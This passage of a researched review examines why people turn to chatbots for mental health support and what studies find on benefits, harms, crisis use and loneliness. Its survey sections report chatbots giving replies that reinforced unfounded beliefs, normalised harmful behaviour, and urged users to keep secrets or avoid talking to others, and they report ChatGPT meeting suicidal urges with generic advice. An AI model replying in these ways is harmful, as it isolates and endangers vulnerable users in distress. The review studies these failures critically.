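In Britain, price matters mainly to people considering private therapy to avoid the NHS queue. Public money covers very little in low-income countries, where government spending on mental health can be as low as US$0.04 per person, compared with up to US$65 in high-income countries, according to the Pan American Health Organization's release *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*. Medicines can also be expensive. A 2022 review cited by WHO found that two common antidepressants cost three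 times the international reference price in the public sector of low-income countries.

### What a chatbot can and cannot replace

Suppose a man who has started having panic attacks must wait 60 days for a therapist. A chatbot can explain tonight what a panic attack is, take him through a breathing exercise and help him write down what he wants to tell the therapist. He can have this conversation while he waits for treatment. A chatbot helps most when care is delayed, because it is needed only until a professional takes over.

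A chatbot also helps people who can't afford care, to the extent that they need someone to talk to. If the man wanted an explanation and a breathing exercise, a free chatbot may give him most of what he would have paid for. If he needs a course of therapy, it still costs as much as before. Refoua and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which privileged people see human therapists and everyone else gets automated companionship. This concern is reasonable, especially if governments start to see chatbots as a reason to fund fewer therapists. But for someone with no other support, the more immediate question is whether using a chatbot is better than going without.

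A chatbot does not replace a missing provider. If nobody within reach can examine the man, he can't find out whether an overactive thyroid is causing his symptoms, and nobody can prescribe him medicine or notice that he has got worse since last month. Grohol adds that a general-purpose chatbot cannot check whether someone is following a safety plan, contact the emergency services or take legal responsibility for its advice. Because the chatbot answers fluently at any hour, people can easily overlook these gaps until they need more than a conversation.

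People in places with the fewest providers are often the least able to use a chatbot. Most households in the least developed countries have no internet access, according to WHO. Many people who go without care have conditions, such as psychosis, for which conversation is a poor substitute. Worldwide, 71% of people with psychosis receive no mental health services.

### After Ash left the UK

In January 2026, Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its free wellbeing chatbot, from the UK because it was unsure how regulators would classify the chatbot. The company then emailed a survey to 7,415 randomly chosen adults who had used Ash in the 90 days before the withdrawal, and 393 answered in February and March. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports where the respondents had turned for emotional or mental health support.

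| Source of support since the withdrawal | Used at all | Relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| None | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Other wellbeing apps | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| NHS services | 14.9% | 4.9% |

Only 13% relied mainly on a private or NHS professional. About twice as many relied mainly on a general-purpose chatbot, and a similar share had no support.

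The 157 people who had turned to general-purpose chatbots could give up to three reasons. Instant access (78.3%) and cost (73.9%) were by far the most common. A third said a chatbot was easier than the NHS or human support, 19.1% valued privacy and 18.5% found it more helpful than the alternatives. The last figure shows that few people chose a chatbot because they thought it was better. It doesn't measure how many found one helpful, because someone who found ChatGPT useful, but no more useful than talking to a friend, would not have chosen that reason. Most people had also used two of their three choices on access and cost, leaving only one for any other reason.

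Of all respondents, 60.2% said their access to support had got worse since they lost Ash, as did 80.7% of those who had sought no other support. Among people who had sought no other support, 56.8% reported lower wellbeing than usual, compared with 41.9% of all respondents. Going without support may have made them feel worse, or those who already felt worst may have lacked the energy to look for it.

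The response rate was only 5.3%, which is a serious weakness. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 22.9% to 31.7% for the share who relied mainly on general-purpose chatbots. That range accounts for chance but not for differences between people who answered and people who did not. Respondents had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, compared with two for non-respondents, who probably had less to replace. The 104 people who named a general-purpose chatbot as their main support make up 1.4% of everyone invited. If nobody else relied mainly on one, the true share would be 1.4%, and if everyone who did not answer the question did, it would be about 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share falls between them.

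The study also lacked a comparison group, and its questions about support covered only the period after the withdrawal. A person who had used ChatGPT alongside Ash for months would therefore look the same as someone who switched to it in January. People also often stop using wellbeing apps of their own accord. A similar survey of users in a country where Ash remained available could have shown how many would have moved to ChatGPT or stopped seeking support anyway.

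Slingshot AI had a financial interest in the findings. Only one of the five authors was independent of the company, and the lead author, who coded the written answers, worked for it at the time. The paper concludes that restricting purpose-built tools may push people towards general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards, an argument that would also help Ash return to the UK. The invitation said the results would inform product and policy work, so users who wanted Ash back had a reason to emphasise their loss. The paper does report unfavourable comments as well. In the written answers, 62 people called general-purpose chatbots inferior to Ash, 43 found them adequate or comparable, and nine criticised Ash, some because it kept asking questions without reaching a resolution.

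Even a perfect version of this survey would be weak evidence on whether a lack of human care leads people to chatbots, because the withdrawal removed a chatbot and left the supply of therapists unchanged. People who lose one chatbot and take up another may do so because they can't get human care or because they like using chatbots. The reasons they gave somewhat support the first explanation, but a free service that answers instantly would also appeal to someone who could see a therapist next week.

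### How users rate chatbots and professionals

Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, surveyed 500 Australian adults in July 2025. Of these, 118 had discussed their mental health with a chatbot, and 82 of those had also seen a professional and completed a second survey. These 82 compared chatbots with professionals on 16 points, using a scale from 1 (strongly prefer AI) to 5 (strongly prefer the professional).

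The median rating was 1 for both cost and ease of access, and 4 for privacy, security, accuracy and the handling of sensitive information. The researchers also scored the balance of preferences for each factor from −1, if everyone with a preference favoured the chatbot, to +1, if they all favoured the professional. Cost scored −0.87, ease of access −0.84 and accuracy +0.65. Professionals were also preferred for emotional support (+0.46) and, by a modest margin, for making people feel understood (+0.34). Neither the chatbot nor the professional had a statistically significant lead for clear and simple information.

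The researchers then asked which kind of support people would want "in an ideal world". Just over half (52.4%) wanted both a professional and a chatbot, 26.8% wanted only a professional and 19.5% wanted only a chatbot. About 72% would therefore still want a chatbot in a world that presumably had no waiting lists or bills, which suggests that shortage does not fully explain why people use them. Several people preferred a chatbot for some subjects because it did not judge them, and one said professionals had judged and gaslit them.

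All 82 people had chosen to talk to a chatbot about their mental health, so they probably liked chatbots more than most people do. They had also all seen a professional at some point, so the comparison leaves out people who have never been able to get care, the group a shortage affects most.

Ueda and colleagues asked a similar question of all 1,805 people in their American survey, including those who had not used AI for support. Respondents rated help from AI and from a professional on a seven-point scale between pairs of words such as "useless" and "useful". Half imagined having a mental health concern and the other half imagined having suicidal thoughts. Professionals scored higher than AI, by 1.7 points for a mental health concern and 2.0 points for suicidal thoughts. People who used AI for support rated AI higher than other respondents did but rated professionals just as highly, so a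 loss of faith in therapists doesn't seem to be why they turned to AI.

Heavy users were an exception. They rated AI 5.6 on average and professionals 5.3 when asked about a mental health concern, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 56 heavy users answered this version of the question. Their high opinion of AI could be a cause or a result of using it so much.

### Does shortage cause chatbot use?

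In one study cited by Refoua and colleagues, 90.1% of users mentioned accessibility and 70.4% mentioned low or no cost when explaining why they used chatbots for support. These answers describe what people like about chatbots, and someone with an excellent therapist could give both, so they don't show that a shortage of care caused the use. To show that, we would need to know what the same people would have done if care had been available.

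Ueda and colleagues found that weekly use of AI for mental health did not vary consistently with income. Compared with people who had never had counselling, people currently in counselling had 2.1 times the odds of such use, and people who had been in counselling in the past had 1.9 times the odds. Both figures are adjusted for differences in depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. People with no close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI this way. If shortage were the main cause, we might instead expect poorer people and people who have never had care to use chatbots most.

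These results are evidence against a simple shortage explanation, but shortage may still be one cause. Income is only a rough guide to access, since a well-paid person may live in a county with no psychologist. The researchers did not report waiting times, insurance or unmet need. Someone in counselling may also have too little care, for example if they see a therapist once a fortnight and their worst nights fall in between. People who have been in therapy may simply be more used to putting their feelings into words.

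Black respondents had about twice the odds of weekly use as white respondents, after the researchers adjusted for income and symptoms. The researchers suggest that limited access to care, stigma and mistrust of services could explain this, but they measured none of these.

Using chatbots might also lead people to see professionals less often. Among 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28.4% said they went less often since they began using AI for support, 14.3% said more often and the rest reported no change. Of those whose counselling had ended, 34.8% reported fewer visits, compared with 15.7% of those still in counselling. Some of that difference is to be expected, because anyone who stopped going altogether is in the first group. About half of the heavy users reported fewer visits, but the survey cannot show whether AI replaced the visits or filled a gap after they ended. It also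 relied on people's memory of how often they went.

On this evidence, shortage probably accounts for some chatbot use, particularly among people who are waiting for care or can't afford it. It doesn't explain why people with a therapist also use chatbots. Other motives, such as not wanting to burden friends, could persist even if therapists were plentiful. Of Americans who went without treatment, 72.9% did so partly because they thought they should cope alone. They might not take up a free appointment, but they might feel that typing to a chatbot still counts as coping alone.

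Researchers could test the effect of shortage by randomly offering early appointments to some people on a waiting list and asking everyone on the list to share their chatbot histories for the following months. Suppose 30% of those still waiting confided in a chatbot each week, compared with 20% of those offered an early appointment. Delay would then account for ten percentage points, or a third of the use among people who were waiting. If the two shares were equal, delay would explain none of the use. Without an experiment, researchers could check whether the use of chatbots for emotional support grows faster in parts of England where waiting times lengthen than in parts where they stay the same. The areas might differ in other ways, so researchers would also need to compare how use was changing in each area before the waiting times diverged.

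## When help exists but asking for it feels costly

Most of the 202 Americans whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and they still confided in a chatbot. Asking another person for help can cost money, but it also takes up that person's time and may worry them or change what they think of the person asking.

Worry about burdening others can lead someone to choose support they consider worse. In an invented example, Omar expects that talking to his sister would do him 8 points of good, but that worrying her would take away 6, leaving a gain of 2. He expects a chatbot to do him 4 points of good without worrying anyone, so he uses the chatbot. If he has misjudged his sister and phoning her would take away only 2 points, he would have gained 6 by phoning.

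### Why people hold back

Many people fear being a burden. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues kept some problems from friends because people get "fatigued" by constant complaining. Another did not want to be a burden, despite being sure that loved ones would never see them as one. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 British adults with conditions such as depression, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, 16 of whom used chatbots for support at least once a day. A 23-year-old man whose father had cancer asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying, because he did not want to add his own troubles to his father's. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who had self-injured, one participant said you could rant "guilt free" to a bot.

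People can fear becoming a burden even without a chatbot to turn to. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, researchers planning an automated text-messaging service held online focus groups with young adults who had a history of suicidal thoughts. Participants named this fear as a major reason for not asking anyone for help.

Others fear judgement. The man whose father had cancer also held things back from his therapist, though he knew he could share them, and felt freer telling ChatGPT. Another man in the British study asked Microsoft's Copilot about sexual anxiety because he was too embarrassed to raise it with a doctor or counsellor. One of the Americans interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues felt judged by real people "even though they're not judging". A friend's promise not to judge would probably do little to reassure someone who feels this way.

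Sometimes the fear of asking for help is well founded. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. One respondent had not come out as LGBTQ+ and lived in a homophobic area, so confiding in family or friends was risky. In about 40% of the accounts, the crisis began with a distressing event involving another person, who was often part of the respondent's support network. One respondent whose only support was a boyfriend turned to AI because the problem was with him.

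Some people doubt that their problem is serious enough to bother a professional with. This is often sensible, since a bad day at work doesn't call for a psychiatrist. But people have to judge this for themselves, and someone whose depression makes them feel undeserving of help may well judge wrongly.

People may also fear what a professional would do. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would watch him if a disclosure led to a hospital stay. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, notes that suicidal young people may fear a professional will tell their parents. A chatbot can't admit anyone to hospital, which makes it feel safer to talk to.

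### How common each reason is

Varadarajan and colleagues began by collecting about 3.3 million posts published in 33 Reddit communities between January 2023 and January 2026. They used software to find posts that resembled sample sentences about both AI use and severe distress, which left 2,008. They read 230 posts closely and identified 27 themes, such as fear of judgement and shame about using AI. When three researchers labelled the same posts separately, they often disagreed about which detailed theme applied. The themes are therefore better suited to developing survey questions than to producing statistics, and the team mainly used them for that purpose.

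The team then recruited survey participants through Prolific, an online research panel. In the past year, every participant had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) had experienced some form of suicidal thinking, including wishing they were dead. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on medication or both, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year.

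Participants could choose several reasons for using AI for support:

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
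| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Some participants worried about being a burden but did not report lacking someone they trusted to talk to. About 126 chose this worry as a reason, and 81 said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Even if all 81 also worried about being a burden, that leaves about 45 who did not report lacking a trusted person.

When the researchers asked for the single most important reason, 49.0% of participants chose an interpersonal one and 18.8% chose cost or delay. The researchers conclude that the social difficulty of asking for help drives this use more than barriers to care do. However, the questionnaire offered four interpersonal reasons and only two about cost or delay, so each interpersonal option drew about 12% on average and each access option about 9%. One of the four, that no trusted person was available at the time, could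 equally count as an access problem. People already in treatment are also less likely than others to be held back by its price. The survey is good evidence that the social difficulty of asking for help matters to people who have care, but it can't show whether it matters more than shortages among chatbot users in general.

Other surveys produced different rankings. Most respondents in the Belgian study by Bernaerts and colleagues ranked constant availability and accessibility highest. In the crisis accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected, 33% of people mentioned fear of judgement, 32% had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and 26% did not want to be a burden. These reasons can be hard to separate. Someone who panics at three in the morning beside a sleeping partner could say either that nobody was available or that they didn't want to wake anyone.

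### Shame among people who have had therapy

Seeing a therapist does not necessarily make it easier to open up to one. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied this among users of Ash, a purpose-built wellbeing tool that Slingshot AI withdrew from the UK. Their analysis covered 395 people who had written about their experience of therapy or why they had never had it. Two coders marked each answer for shame or stigma (18.8% of people), trouble getting care (17.5%) and cost (24.3%).

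People who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those who did not, after the researchers adjusted for the other barriers, age, gender and comfort discussing mental health. People who mentioned trouble with access rated it 0.31 points higher, while mentioning cost made no clear difference. The link with shame appeared only among people who had seen a professional. In that group, those who mentioned shame gave an average rating of 4.46, and the rest gave 3.82. Among people who had never seen a professional, both averages were 3.96.

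One explanation is that some people go to therapy, still feel too ashamed to speak freely and then find it easier to type to a machine. Another is that the two groups answered different questions. The researchers asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, and invited people who had seen one to share any other thoughts about the experience. People who responded by describing feeling judged were probably dissatisfied with therapy, and so may have been more inclined to praise an alternative. Only 46 people with therapy experience in this comparison mentioned shame.

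People who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions with Ash than those who did not, and people who mentioned access had 64% more, but people who mentioned shame had no more than others. Shame did predict how much people in this sample valued the chatbot. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, and a third received research funding from it. The results may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots.

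### Similar benefits, unequal harms

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of people found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3.0% found them harmful or destabilising that often.

People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits. Those with such thoughts reported more reliance on AI, more attachment to it and more harmful replies. The largest gap was in harmful replies, at 0.57 standard deviations, and the gap in reliance was 0.47. Even on harmful replies the two groups overlap a great deal, since a randomly chosen person with suicidal thoughts would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 66% of the time.

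The researchers counted three kinds of harmful reply. Among participants, 46.0% had received replies that reinforced an unfounded or unrealistic belief, 28.2% replies that encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, and 14.4% replies that discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping something secret. Overall, 54.0% had received at least one kind, including 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 44.1% of those without. Nineteen of the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year had received such a reply.

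These figures are much higher than the 3.0% who often found the conversations harmful, partly because they include replies that people had received only rarely. Another reason may be that people don't always recognise a harmful reply. Of the 29 participants whom a chatbot had discouraged from talking to others, six thought chatbots should do this.

People who used AI more often were no more likely to report harmful replies, so heavier use does not explain the difference between the groups. People in a worse state may raise riskier subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to answer badly. They may also remember bad replies better, or the replies may have worsened their state. The evidence comes from a single questionnaire about the past twelve months, and the researchers saw none of the conversations, so they can't tell which of these explanations apply.

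AI was the only source of mental health support for about 33 participants. Seventy per cent of them had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants. The AI-only group was no more distressed than the others in the month before the survey and did not use AI more often.

### Suggesting a friend or suggesting a professional

Chatbots can suggest a professional or crisis service to someone in trouble, and 89.1% of participants had seen one do so. Participants overwhelmingly approved, and fewer than 2% of those who had received the suggestion thought it was wrong. Yet people who had received it more often were no more likely to say they had contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association) or someone they trusted (0.91).

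Suggestions to contact a friend, relative, peer or community group were associated with twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were. The two kinds of suggestion were about equally common, so the difference is not due to one being too rare to measure.

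This is a correlation between two things that people remembered, so it doesn't establish that chatbots should send people to their friends. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned getting on with her, and such a user is more likely to call her anyway. Someone who did call may also remember the suggestion better. Researchers could test the effect by randomly varying which suggestion a chatbot makes and asking users a week later whom they had contacted.

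Still, a referral alone might achieve little, plausibly because it directs people to help without addressing what kept them from seeking it. A phone number does not, for example, arrange care for a husband with Alzheimer's disease. In the crisis accounts collected by Ajmani and colleagues, nobody reported calling a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One person grew frustrated by this and went to sleep. More than half of respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis.

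Many did take another step. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have taken these steps without the conversation. Ajmani and colleagues suggest that chatbots should connect users with other people, for example by helping them work out whom to contact and what to say.

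Varadarajan and colleagues make a similar proposal for people who fear being a burden. A chatbot could help them write a short message asking whether a friend has time to talk, which lets the friend say no. They cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient it would be. If these errors also occur in a mental health crisis, people like Omar who take every worry to a chatbot would miss chances to find out they were wrong. But the experiments did not involve such crises, and some people really are unsafe to confide in. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that programmes that identify and address a person's reasons for avoiding help have shown promise in suicide prevention, but nobody has tested whether chatbots can do this.

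Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible chatbot replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Participants' favourite acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. They were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

People at higher risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered resources or a human over replies that mainly continued the conversation. The researchers took the average rank of the three replies that continued the conversation and subtracted the average rank of the three that offered resources or a human, so a positive score means a preference for resources or a human. The score was 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people who had them, and 0.07 among people with at least two signs of high risk. These preferences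 are about an imagined case, and what people prefer may not be what would keep them safe. But if a chatbot hands people over automatically, those who most need help may learn not to tell it about their suicidal thoughts.

### Chatbots in a personal crisis

The largest of these studies took place in a clinic and produced much less favourable results. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) questioned new patients at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic in Essen, Germany, from October 2025 to March 2026. Of the 812 patients who said whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health, 245 (30.1%) had. These patients were 35 on average, compared with 44 for the others, and women had about twice the odds of having consulted a chatbot that men had. Most of the 245 used ChatGPT.

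Patients in therapy at the time were about as likely to have used a chatbot (31.6%) as patients who had never had therapy (27.3%). This agrees with the American evidence that having a therapist does not stop people from using chatbots. The paper swaps the labels for chatbot users and non-users among the patients in therapy, but the study's overall total shows which figure refers to users.

Of the 197 chatbot users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one. The abstract reports that 67.7% of these found it unhelpful. The detailed results, which divide patients by how often they had recently used a chatbot for mental health, add up to the same figure:

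| Recent use | Not used in a crisis | Used, helpful | Used, not helpful | Share of crisis users who found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 7 | 17 | 29% |
| Weekly | 32 | 23 | 52 | 31% |
| Daily | 4 | 9 | 13 | 41% |
| Total | 76 | 39 | 82 | 32% |

Even among daily users, more than half who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful. Another 48 chatbot users skipped the question. If all 48 had used a chatbot in a crisis, the unhelpful share would fall to 49% if they all found it helpful, or rise to 77% if they all found it unhelpful.

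Diel and colleagues asked about a personal crisis without defining the term, so one patient may have taken it to mean suicidal thoughts and another a break-up. Patients could answer only "no", "yes and helpful" or "yes but not helpful", which left no middle option for someone whom a chatbot had calmed for ten minutes.

The American studies give a much more positive picture:

| Study | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
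|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 202 adults who had used AI for support | Conversations in general | 74.8% found them helpful often or very often |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | The 107 for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important | Help with staying safe | 61% got it often or almost every time |
| Ajmani and colleagues | 53 adults who had used AI in a crisis | Their most memorable crisis conversation | 79.2% were satisfied |
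| Diel and colleagues | 121 patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis | Use in a personal crisis | 32.2% found it helpful |

Part of the difference may come from what people were rating. A chatbot that helps with a quarrel may fail someone in danger. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, AI fell furthest short of what people wanted when the goal was staying safe. The German patients rated their general experience with chatbots a lukewarm 59 out of 100 on average, but viewed them less favorably for crises. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because Ajmani and colleagues also asked about crises and found that most people were satisfied.

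Recruitment probably matters more. People go to a psychotherapy clinic because they still need help, so the German sample would leave out anyone for whom a chatbot was enough. The American studies have the opposite problem. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, asking for people who had used AI in a crisis, and their survey took about 45 minutes. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and been disappointed would have had little reason to take part. The German patients also filled in their form at a clinic where they hoped to get treatment, so some may have been reluctant to praise a substitute.

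Distress may also make a chatbot's replies harder to use. German patients who found a chatbot unhelpful in a crisis rated its answers 54 out of 100 for how understandable they were, compared with 71 among patients who had not used one in a crisis. Diel and colleagues suggest that people in acute distress may struggle to follow the answers, or that a bad experience may have lowered all their ratings. The first explanation seems plausible because the chatbots in Volpato and colleagues' study gave long replies.

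None of these studies measured whether people were safer after using a chatbot. A conversation can feel helpful and still do harm. That may have happened to the few German patients who described using chatbots to count calories or lose weight, one of whom had bulimia.

The British participants whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed considered chatbots useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Some still used one when they urgently needed help. A 62-year-old woman opened ChatGPT at two in the morning during a family conflict because she had nobody to talk to. She had been told to expect a wait of four months or more for professional support. If many of the German patients were in a similar position, that could explain why most chatbot users in the clinic had tried one in a crisis and why most of those were disappointed.

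## Loneliness after one conversation and over a year

In experiments, people usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot that responds sympathetically. But most studies that followed people for weeks or months found no lasting benefit, and two of the largest found signs that people became lonelier.

### How researchers measure loneliness

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. A standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose short version asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the registration of a French trial, describes the usual scoring. People answer each of the three items with 1 (hardly ever or never), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), and researchers add up the answers to get a score from 3 to 9. Someone who often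 feels left out, sometimes lacks companionship and hardly ever feels isolated scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, used the same three items but asked how people felt at that moment. Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale. The two versions can give different results for the same person. A widow who has just enjoyed a 15-minute conversation may truthfully report that she doesn't feel left out now but often does.

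### What lonely users asked of ChatGPT

Some of the earliest evidence on loneliness and general-purpose chatbots comes from conversation logs. De Wynter (2024), in *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, studied 79,951 conversations between users and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, held through a website that gave anonymous access. De Wynter used a newer model, GPT-4o, to label the conversations. Excluding tasks such as coding and writing, GPT-4o classed about 8% of them as lonely. De Wynter then read 500 of the lonely conversations.

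Leaving out conversations with violent, harmful or sexual content, users in 37% of the lonely conversations sought advice or validation or were simply reaching out to someone. They asked how to talk to a teenage daughter, where to meet people, or how to date with social anxiety. One man spent 12 turns discussing his marriage, and when ChatGPT recommended a counsellor, he said he needed someone to listen. Another user asked it to chat because they felt sad and lonely, but nine turns later they were still distressed that they were "talking with a computer program". A third was upset to learn that ChatGPT would not remember them next time.

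ChatGPT often replied with sympathy and sensible suggestions, but it did badly when users were in danger. When one user described frequent suicidal urges, it recommended self-compassion. The user objected that they didn't like themselves very much, and ChatGPT responded with a list of ways to practise self-compassion. The conversation ended there. In the five conversations that dealt explicitly with suicidal thoughts, it mostly suggested professional help or an unspecified local emergency number, and in one it recommended relaxation and physical activity. De Wynter saw it give a hotline number only once, when it gave a US number to someone with depression who had said their city had no healthcare resources.

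The models in these logs are long out of date, so the failures describe chatbots from 2023 and early 2024 better than current ones. The sample was also unusual, with violent, harmful or sexual content in 55% of the lonely conversations, compared with 20% of the whole sample. Anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted such content.

Lonely conversations were longer than average, at 12 turns compared with 5. People may have found comfort in them, or they may have kept trying because they hadn't found any. The transcripts don't show which, because nobody asked the users how lonely they felt afterwards.

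### Feeling heard

Someone can be lonely in a busy household if nobody there seems to understand them. Psychologists call the sense that another person understands your thoughts and feelings, and receives them with attention, empathy and respect, "feeling heard". If a lack of this contributes to loneliness, a conversation that supplies it should bring some relief. There is evidence for this among humans. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes at a time.

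A chatbot can imitate much of what a good listener does. It can reply at once, refer to what the person said earlier, name what they are feeling and ask about it. The person may then feel heard, even while knowing that the chatbot feels nothing.

De Freitas and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments with American adults. They built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's models instead of using the public version of ChatGPT, and instructed it to be sociable or, in later experiments, caring and friendly. In the 2023 experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube or doing nothing. In the 2024 experiment, people talked to Jessie, to an assistant that used formal and unemotional language, or to a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

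| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| 2023: another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| 2023: YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| 2023: nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| 2024: AI companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| 2024: unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| 2024: very limited bot | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 |

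The 2023 experiment is the weaker of the two. About half the recruits failed a comprehension check, which left between 37 and 58 people in each row of the table, although the results were similar when the researchers included everyone. The paper concludes that the companion helped and YouTube did not, because the change after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance. This does not show that the companion reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. The YouTube group also began with the lowest loneliness, so it had less room to improve.

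The human partner in that experiment was a stranger, a paid online worker who had not been told to be kind. Jessie therefore matched a chat with a stranger, which is a much lower standard than a chat with a friend.

The 2024 experiment was much larger, with between 441 and 492 people in each group, and it says more about why the companion worked. People rated how far they had felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The average was 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the unemotional assistant and 12 for the limited bot. The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did, and feeling heard statistically accounted for about 6.1 of those points. How competently the chatbot managed the conversation accounted for about 1.2. (The two sum to slightly more than the whole because the estimates are separate. The paper attaches the 1.2 to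 the limited bot, but the competence ratings fit only the comparison with the assistant.)

This supports but doesn't prove the idea that feeling heard brings relief. People rated the chatbot and their own loneliness in the same sitting, so someone who happened to leave in a better mood may have rated the chatbot as more understanding.

The researchers told their assistant to avoid personal interaction, which made it colder than the real ChatGPT. In the transcripts that Volpato and colleagues collected, chatbots validated people's feelings and asked personal questions. A general-purpose chatbot probably reduces momentary loneliness by between 2 points, as the assistant did, and 9 points, as Jessie did, depending on how warmly it replies.

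Asking people about loneliness just before a chat might also prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. To check for this, the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked only after the conversation. People who had talked to the companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited bot.

### Whether the relief lasted overnight

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in April 2024. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and reported their loneliness before and after, while a control group only reported their loneliness, once a day. The analysis included the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

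Loneliness fell after every daily session, from an average of 36.6 before the chat to 30.7 after it. The researchers conclude that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". This is accurate for each session, but readers could easily take it to mean that the chatbot left people less lonely at the end of the week.

But the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, by an estimated 1.4 points a day, compared with 0.9 in the chatbot group. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. They also estimate that people who had just talked to Jessie scored about 5.5 points below the control group. That puts the control group at roughly 36 (30.7 plus 5.5), almost the same as the chatbot group before its daily chats. So when people returned to Jessie the next day, they seem to have been about as lonely as people who had never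 used it.

A nightly six-point drop in loneliness could still be valuable to someone who finds evenings hard, even if the relief is temporary.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Several trials have since tested whether chatting every day has a more lasting effect on loneliness. The University of British Columbia in Canada reports one of its own in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they had never met, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15.

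Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the peer group's fall was statistically significant. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a person or the chatbot, Sam, so the peer group's larger fall was not due to more messaging. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

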